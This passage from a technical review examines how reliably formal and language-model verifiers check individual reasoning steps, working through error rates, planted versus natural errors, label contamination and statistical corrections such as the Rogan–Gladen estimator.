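Sadeddine and Suchanek also built a verifier, VANESSA, that uses grammatical patterns to split steps into basic statements instead of having a language model translate whole steps into logic. For example, it splits "Alex plays football and eats pasta" into two basic statements joined by "and", and doesn't break either one down further. A small language model then decides whether one basic statement implies another, such as whether playing football implies doing sports. Finally, a program checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises and these implications.

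Without the language model, VANESSA rarely accepts an invalid step but rejects many valid ones, because it can't match different phrases that mean the same thing. Adding the language model makes it perform about as well as verifiers that consist entirely of language models, but also creates a new source of false positives, since a wrongly assumed implication can fill the gap that makes a step invalid.

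In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) present MATP, which uses GPT-4o to translate the premises, steps and conclusion of a solution into first-order logic. The prover Vampire then checks whether each step is provable from the premises, refutable or neither. Most of the errors the researchers studied occurred naturally in the 10,830 solutions that ten language models wrote for the main experiment. For a separate test, they planted errors in solutions to ProntoQA puzzles by adding a negated premise, by removing key steps and adding irrelevant ones, or by doing both.

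MATP identified the type of solution in 198 of 200 cases in the planted test. On natural solutions to ProntoQA puzzles, in samples that the researchers checked by hand, it labelled every step correctly for eight of the ten models. Its average macro F1 score, which weights the three possible labels equally, was 94.3 out of 100. On FOLIO, which is closer to everyday language, the average was 84.4. Like the scores in Hard2Verify, this suggests that the material can matter more than whether somebody planted the errors. A macro F1 score doesn't separate the loss due to false positives from the loss due to false negatives.

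The 84.4 also overstates how well a verifier would perform in use. If the prover's verdict on the final conclusion contradicts the known answer, MATP translates the problem again, up to a limit. It gave up on 31.9% of the FOLIO solutions because no attempt produced usable logic with the right verdict. A verifier without the answer couldn't recognise many of these bad translations and would have to rely on them.

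### Omissions, vague claims and leaps

A corruption in FaithformBench changes a conclusion, so a particular symbol or word is usually wrong. Natural errors don't always have a wrong symbol or word. When a model skips a necessary argument, the sentence it does write may be true.

Pandit and colleagues count an unsupported step as incorrect, because olympiad graders give no credit for unsupported claims. In a Lean pipeline, the prover may find the missing argument itself and accept the step. That is correct if the pipeline is checking validity, but by the graders' standard it misses an error. Planted errors that make a step invalid can't reveal this disagreement.

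Vague claims can instead lead a verifier to flag harmless steps. In a FOLIO solution, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a pet dog is a type of pet. GPT-4o translated this as "every dog is a pet", which the premises don't support, so MATP marked the step as unproven. LeanSide made the same kind of mistake with vague student writing. FaithformBench probably contains less of this vagueness because its steps come from orderly solutions that annotators had approved.

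Models also invent premises. Sadeddine and Suchanek illustrate this with a puzzle in which every game on a list either won critical acclaim or sold a million copies. One game was not acclaimed, so it must have sold a million. Their flawed solution uses the false premise that the game *was* acclaimed and an invented rule that acclaimed games sell a million copies, but it still reaches the right answer. The last step is valid because its conclusion follows from these premises. Sadeddine and Suchanek therefore check separately whether each premise comes from the problem or an earlier conclusion. A verifier that checks only validity should accept the step, and its false positive rate would not reflect the invented premise.

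Sometimes every step is correct but the solution still fails to solve the problem. In an example from Zheng, Li and colleagues, the task is to decide whether Fiona is not big, but GPT-3.5 proves that Anne is big. A step verifier that accepts these steps has not made an error.

### Errors that carry on

Much like Chi and Wang, Pandit and colleagues label every step that derives from an earlier mistake as incorrect, even if the derivation is sound. At least four of their 200 solutions have no incorrect steps, so at most 196 of the 780 incorrect steps can be the first in their solution. The remaining 584 or more, about three quarters, come after another incorrect step. Some of these contain new mistakes, but others may be valid steps from a false premise, like the sum that starts from 118 orange candies.

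The labels count accepting those valid steps as an error, so the false positive rates of 86% for GPT-4.1 and 21% for GPT-5 may overstate how often the models accept invalid steps. Finding the first error is a task that avoids this problem, and GPT-4.1 did very badly there too. MATP has a similar convention, because it tests each step against the original premises rather than the steps before it.

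The text after a natural error tends to carry it forward, while the text after a planted error often still uses the old value, as in the theorems that Gui and colleagues edited. A judge that relies on consistency would therefore find natural errors harder to detect. A formaliser that sees the surrounding text might also be less inclined to correct them, because nothing nearby indicates the right value.

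### What planted errors are still good for

A planted error is in a known location and can be compared with an almost identical valid step. Natural errors have no matching valid step and tend to occur in harder passages, and people who are unsure of their argument may write less clearly. Some of the difference that Guo and colleagues found between correct and incorrect steps could therefore be due to the incorrect steps being harder to translate, regardless of the errors they contained. In FaithformBench, the two steps in a pair differ only in the corruption, so general difficulty can't explain why a formaliser turns so many invalid steps into true theorems.

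Planted errors are also quick to produce. Labelling the steps in Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours of human work, or over 16 minutes per step. A program can corrupt thousands of steps in seconds, although checking that the results are invalid takes longer. A developer who wants to know whether a new formaliser corrects fewer errors than the old one will find a large set of matched pairs more useful than a few hundred natural errors of mixed difficulty.

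ProcessBench would allow a fairly direct test of whether the rates carry over to natural errors. FaithformBench left out 2,221 of its solutions, in which annotators had located the first error. These errors are natural, and they come from the same models and problem sets as FaithformBench's valid steps. Researchers could extract the faulty steps with their premises, discard those that are merely badly justified, and run the same eight formalisers on the rest. If people also corrected each faulty step with the smallest possible change, every natural error would have a valid counterpart.

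## From measured rates to the reliability of a verifier

Users of a verifier want to know how often a step it accepts is wrong and how many sound solutions it rejects. FaithformBench's rates don't give either figure directly, because they describe a formaliser's performance on a set in which half the steps are invalid. Before converting the rates into these figures, a developer has to decide what the verifier does when the prover reaches no verdict on a step.

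### Accepting or rejecting undecided steps

A step is undecided if the prover neither proves nor refutes its translation, or if there is no usable translation. A strict verifier accepts a step only if the prover proves its translation, so it rejects every undecided step. A lenient verifier rejects a step only if the prover refutes its translation, so it accepts every undecided step.

Formaliser A, the invented example from earlier, shows how much the rule matters. These are its results, with invented counts for the valid steps added:

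| | Proved | Refuted | Inconclusive | No usable translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 valid steps | 80 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 100 corrupted steps | 30 | 40 | 18 | 12 |

The same results give very different error rates under different rules:

| Rule | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: accept only proved steps | 20% | 30% |
| Accept proved and inconclusive steps | 13% | 48% |
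| Lenient: reject only refuted steps | 5% | 60% |

FaithformBench would report an FNR of 5% and an FPR of 30% for this formaliser. No verifier that must accept or reject every step has both rates, because the 5% comes from the lenient rule and the 30% from the strict one. Cornish and colleagues have a good reason to define the rates this way, since an inconclusive result doesn't show that the formaliser made a mistake. But a developer who quotes the two numbers as a verifier's error rates overstates how accurate a verifier built from these components can be.

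The two rates do fit a verifier that may leave undecided steps to a person. In the example, that person would check 45 of the 200 steps.

The weight of an undecided result as evidence against a step depends on its cause. *LeanPRM* (2026), which uses Lean to label steps for training a verifier, sorts the failures by cause. In one attempted proof, the writer proposes n = 1 as a number that exceeds an arbitrary N. The Lean code fails at the step that needs this bound, and the mathematics is wrong. In another, the step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the Lean code names the library theorem in a form that the installed version of the library doesn't accept. An audit of 30 steps with failures like the second found that 26 were sound, though a strict verifier would have rejected all 30. The developers therefore excluded such failures from their training data.

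Repeated attempts won't get every valid step verified either. *StepProof* (2025), which checks written proofs step by step, found that most of the steps it could prove took only a few attempts, while many others couldn't be turned into provable formal statements at all. It addresses this by changing the text, making each step a separate claim that can be checked formally and breaking up long chains of equations. That is feasible for someone writing a proof for the verifier, but less so for a developer who has to check whatever a model produces.

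### Why a stronger prover can cause more false positives

Suppose a stronger prover settles all 25 of formaliser A's inconclusive statements. Of the 18 that came from corrupted steps, it proves 10 and refutes 8. Of the 7 that came from valid steps, it proves 6 and refutes 1. The error rates change as follows:

| Rule | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% → 14% | 30% → 40% |
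| Lenient | 5% → 6% | 60% → 52% |

The strict verifier now accepts more valid steps, but also ten more invalid ones. The formaliser had already turned those ten into true statements, which went unnoticed because the weak prover failed to prove them.

For the lenient verifier, the extra refutations remove false positives. They also add a false negative, because one of them refutes a false statement that the formaliser had produced from a valid step.

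The prover in FaithformBench was a small model with two attempts per theorem. A developer who builds a strict verifier from one of the same formalisers, but with a better prover or more attempts, should therefore expect a false positive rate at least as high as the published one on the same steps. The developer would have to measure both rates again after every change of prover. Publishing only the increase in accepted valid steps would overstate the benefit of the change.

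### Correcting for steps with the wrong label

About 2% of FaithformBench's corrupted steps may still be valid, and accepting them inflates the false positive rate. We can estimate by how much from three numbers:

- c, the contamination rate
- f, the share of truly invalid steps that the verifier accepts
- t, the share of valid steps that the verifier accepts.

A share 1 − c of the corrupted steps are invalid, and the verifier accepts them at rate f. The rest are valid, and it presumably accepts them at rate t. Therefore:

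- observed FPR = (1 − c)f + ct
- f = (observed FPR − ct) ÷ (1 − c)

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of valid steps. If the observed FPR is 0.30 and c is 0.022, f is (0.30 − 0.0198) ÷ 0.978, or about 0.287, so the correction hardly matters. But if the observed FPR and c are both 0.05, f is (0.05 − 0.045) ÷ 0.95, or about 0.005, because nine tenths of the apparent false positives were correct acceptances.

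Wrong labels therefore matter most for good verifiers, and the correction is also least reliable for them. With an observed FPR of 0.05 and t = 0.9, a contamination rate of 0.9% gives f = 0.042, and a rate of 3% gives f = 0.024. The human audit of the corruptions was too small to rule out either contamination rate.

The assumption that the verifier accepts still-valid corruptions as often as other valid steps may also be wrong. Corrupted steps that remain valid may be harder to prove than the originals, for example if a bound in an inequality has become tighter. If the verifier accepted only half of them, f would rise from 0.005 to 0.026 in the second example, but only from 0.287 to 0.296 in the first. When the formula gives a negative number, either c or this assumption must be wrong, or the result is due to sampling error.

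Contamination affects comparisons between verifiers less, because both are tested on the same mislabelled steps. It changes the difference between their rates only slightly, unless one accepts many more valid steps than the other. With acceptance rates of 90% and 60% for valid steps and c = 0.022, contamination makes the first verifier look worse by 0.3 × 0.022, or about 0.7 percentage points.

Labeling mistakes in the valid half have the same effect. Judging by the dissenting votes in ProcessBench, about 1.1% of the supposedly valid steps could be invalid. A verifier that rejects 70% of invalid steps would then correctly reject about 0.8% of the valid half, and these rejections would be counted as false negatives. This is negligible if the observed false-negative rate is 20%, but it is more than a third of an observed rate of 2%.

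### How precise the rates are

Cornish and colleagues give a margin of error of at most 3 percentage points, which is about right if the steps are independent. With 1,282 steps and a rate near one half, the 95% margin would be 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,282), or 2.7 points.

But errors in steps from the same solution tend to occur together, and the 1,179 solutions have about 10.8 steps each. To account for this, statisticians multiply the variance by a design effect:

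- design effect = 1 + (steps per solution − 1) × correlation

Nobody has published the correlation for this benchmark. A value of 0.1 would give a design effect of 1 + 9.8 × 0.1, or about 1.98, so 1,282 steps would contain as much information as about 650 independent ones. The margin grows by the square root of 1.98, from 2.7 to 3.9 points. (For a problem set with shorter solutions, it would grow less.)

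The published results are detailed enough to calculate the margin of error without guessing the correlation. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) estimates margins with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recalculates the result, and recommends resampling the unit that matches the design of the test. For FaithformBench, that unit would be the solution. A program would draw 1,179 solutions at random, with some appearing several times and others not at all, include every pair of steps from each, and recalculate the rates. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the results shows the margin of error. To compare two formalisers, the program should use the same draw for both, since they translated the same steps.

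Across all 12,784 pairs, the margin would be about 1.2 points even with a correlation of 0.1. With a margin that small, a contamination rate of two or three per cent can be a bigger source of error than chance. More steps from the same pipeline would reduce the margin but not the contamination rate.

### How often an accepted step is wrong

The share of accepted steps that are invalid depends on the base rate, which is the share of steps that are invalid before any checking. A false positive rate of 30% therefore doesn't mean that 30% of accepted steps are invalid.

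Suppose a model writes 1,000 steps, of which 50 are invalid, and the strict verifier built on formaliser A checks them. It accepts 80% of the 950 valid steps and 30% of the 50 invalid ones:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 760 | 190 |
| Invalid | 15 | 35 |

Of the 775 accepted steps, 15 (1.9%) are invalid, compared with 35 (15.6%) of the 225 rejected steps. Most rejections are therefore false alarms, and a person reviewing them would find about five valid steps for every invalid one.

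The 1.9% share of invalid steps is low mostly because the model that wrote the steps made few errors. A verifier that accepted every step would leave 5% invalid. This one reduces the share to 1.9% but also discards a fifth of the valid steps.

In FaithformBench, half the steps are invalid. The next table applies the same two acceptance rates to different base rates.

| Share of steps that are invalid | Invalid among accepted | Invalid among rejected |
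|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 15.6% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 28.0% |
| 42% | 21.4% | 71.7% |
| 50% | 27.3% | 77.8% |

The middle rows correspond to real collections. About 10% of the steps in the student proofs that Guo and colleagues collected were incorrect, since even an incorrect proof often contains only one or a few wrong steps. In the olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify, 42% of the steps were counted as incorrect, including sound steps that built on earlier mistakes.

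The table varies only the base rate and keeps the acceptance rates fixed. In practice, the acceptance rates would probably change too, because harder mathematics produces both more errors and more failed translations.

At a base rate of 5%, about 30% of the steps that the prover refutes in this example are invalid, compared with about 10% of the steps it leaves undecided. If a person has time to review only some of the rejected steps, it is better to start with the refuted ones.

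### From single steps to whole solutions

Suppose a verifier rejects a solution if it rejects any step. If it wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps, and these mistakes are independent, a valid 20-step solution passes with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With the strict verifier's false negative rate of 20%, the probability is about 1%. For 90% of valid 20-step solutions to pass, the verifier could wrongly reject only about 0.5% of valid steps.

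The verifier rejects fewer valid solutions when its mistakes cluster in the same solutions. With the correlation of 0.1 used above, a standard model of clustered errors (the beta-binomial) gives a pass rate of about 58% instead of 36%. If the mistakes clustered perfectly, so that the verifier rejected either all the steps of a valid solution or none, 95% of valid solutions would pass.

In a study by Guo and colleagues, students submitted 56 fully correct proofs. The system reported an error in 11 of them (20%) and called another 4 incomplete (7%). It seemed much more reliable on individual steps, misjudging 3.9% of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully. Proofs in the study averaged about 8.5 steps. If mistakes occurred independently at this rate, the system would make at least one in about 29% of proofs of that length. The observed shares are somewhat lower, but with only 56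 proofs the difference could be due to chance.

If a verifier's mistakes are independent, passing every check in a long solution is no stronger evidence against a single error than passing every check in a short one. Suppose one 20-step solution is valid and another has 19 valid steps and an invalid one. The verifier has to accept 19 valid steps in both, so only the remaining step affects their relative chances of passing. The lenient verifier accepts 95% of valid steps and 60% of invalid ones, so the valid solution is only about 1.6 times as likely to pass. With the strict verifier it is about 2.7 times as likely to pass, but hardly any solutions of this length pass. Solutions with several errors are easier to catch, because the verifier has to miss every error for the solution to pass.

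This is a good reason not to require that every step pass. Liu and colleagues expect the small network that scores whole solutions in *Safe* to tolerate imperfect translations. Its score can reflect how common it is for an otherwise sound solution to have one unproved step. However, the network learns what typically accompanies a right answer, so its score doesn't guarantee that every step has a proof.

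### Estimating how many steps are invalid

Developers may also want to use a verifier to estimate how often a model reasons badly. The share of steps that the verifier rejects can be far from the true rate. In the example with 1,000 steps, the verifier rejects 22.5% of them, but only 5% are invalid.

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for a similar problem in medicine, where an imperfect test over- or undercounts the people who have a disease. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive it for language-model judges. In the terms used here, let p be the true share of invalid steps. The verifier rejects some of them correctly and also rejects some valid steps:

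- share rejected = p(1 − FPR) + (1 − p)FNR

Solving this for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

- p = (share rejected − FNR) ÷ (1 − FPR − FNR)

For the strict verifier this is (0.225 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.30 − 0.20), which recovers the 5%. Both rates must come from the same decision rule. Replacing the 0.20 with FaithformBench's FNR of 5%, which counts only refutations, would raise the estimate to 27%.

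The denominator is Youden's J, a common measure of a test's quality. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that rejects valid and invalid steps equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator, and Chen and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/J².

Suppose a developer measures the rates on 12,784 pairs and runs the verifier on 10,000 new steps, of which 5% are invalid. With J = 0.5, the margin of error for the estimated share of invalid steps is about 2 percentage points, even if we ignore clustering. If the verifier accepted 70% of invalid steps instead of 30%, J would fall to 0.1 and the margin would grow to about 10 points, twice the actual share of invalid steps.

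The formula fails at J = 0. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case in an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. In 100 generated test conversations, the agent's automatic quality gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. If a gate never rejects anything, its output is the same whether 1% or 50% of the conversations are faulty, so no correction can recover the true share.

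The decision rule was again the cause. The language-model judge behind the gate had often detected the defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate reacted only when the agent crashed, failed to answer or violated a fixed assertion. A test of the judge alone would have missed this. Similarly, the rates used in the Rogan–Gladen formula have to describe the complete verifier as it runs, including how it handles undecided steps.

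### When benchmark rates don't transfer

The estimator assumes that the verifier makes errors at the same rates on the benchmark and on the new steps. If the rates differ, the resulting bias is approximately:

- bias = [(1 − p) × increase in FNR − p × increase in FPR] ÷ J

where J is the value from the benchmark. Suppose natural errors are harder to catch than planted ones, so that the strict verifier's FPR is 50% in use instead of 30%. With 5% invalid steps, the estimate drops from 5% to 3%. Now suppose instead that the FPR transfers but the new steps are harder to formalise, so that the FNR rises from 20% to 25%. The estimate jumps to 14.5%.

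The smaller change does more damage because it affects 95% of the steps. When few steps are invalid, therefore, having representative valid steps in the benchmark matters at least as much as having representative planted errors. FaithformBench's selection favours easier mathematics, which could make the measured FNR too low. The difference between planted and natural errors matters more as the share of invalid steps rises.

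A verifier's FPR is an average over different kinds of invalid steps. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge did best on defects visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, and worst on those that required comparing several turns of the conversation. A step verifier could also miss some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose it accepts 10% of steps with a changed number and 70% of steps with a missing condition. On a benchmark where 90% of the errors are changed numbers and the rest are missing conditions, its FPR is 16%. If the two kinds are equally common in use, the same verifier's FPR is 40%.

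A verifier's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the text. Fiedler had two language models judge answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. In mathematics, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 on Gemma's answers and 0.52 on Qwen's. In biology, the values were 0.09 and 0.38. Correcting both models' results with error rates measured on only one model's answers led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better. In a simulation with a J of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, this shared correction was worse than no correction.

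The valid steps in FaithformBench all come from Qwen and Llama models. Applying its rates to steps from another model relies on the same assumption that failed for Fiedler's biology questions.

Retraining a verifier can change its rates too. *LeanPRM* compares three versions of its verifier on ProcessBench, after 532, 1,282 and 1,332 training updates. The number of solutions in which the verifier flagged a step before the first error in the reference labels rose from 158 to 236 to 379. Some of these early flags are intended, because the verifier learned to flag true steps that lack a justification, which are often labelled correct in ProcessBench. But the rise from 236 to 379 took only fifty updates, so rates measured on one version may soon be out of date.

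### Labelling a sample from the text itself

A developer can avoid the problem of transfer by having people label some of the new steps. *Prediction-powered inference*, the main alternative that Chen and colleagues examine, uses these labels to correct the verifier's average without needing the FPR or the FNR. Suppose the verifier rejects 22.5% of 10,000 steps. People label another 500 steps from the same source and find 25 invalid ones, while the verifier rejects 110 of the same 500. It has overcounted by 85 out of 500, or 17 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the share of invalid steps is 5.5%.

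Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator when both use the same human-labelled set. They also recommend versions that give the verifier's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. With 5% invalid steps and the strict verifier's error rates, the 500 human labels alone give a margin of about 1.9 points. The basic method increases this to about 3.7 points because it adds the verifier's own noise. With the best weighting, the margin is about 1.8 points, so the 10,000 automatic verdicts barely improve on the human labels alone.

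Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, reach a similar conclusion about a different question, whether a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit. They convert this limit into one on the share of outputs that the judge rejects. (They call a wrongly rejected output a false positive, so the labels are swapped here.) For a limit of 5%, the strict verifier would have to reject fewer than 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 22.5% of the steps. Their test subtracts a safety margin from the converted limit, which also covers the uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates. They show that their test outperforms a test that uses only the human labels only if the judge is good enough. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, every practical method they compared did worse than a hypothetical test that knew the judge's error rates exactly.

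A developer could also use human labels from the text itself to measure the false positive rate (FPR) on natural errors, but this takes far more labels. If 25 of 500 labelled steps are invalid, a measured FPR of 30% has a margin of error of about 18 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 320 invalid steps, or about 6,500 labelled steps if 5% are invalid. At the Hard2Verify annotators' pace of 16 minutes per step, labelling them would take more than 1,700 hours.
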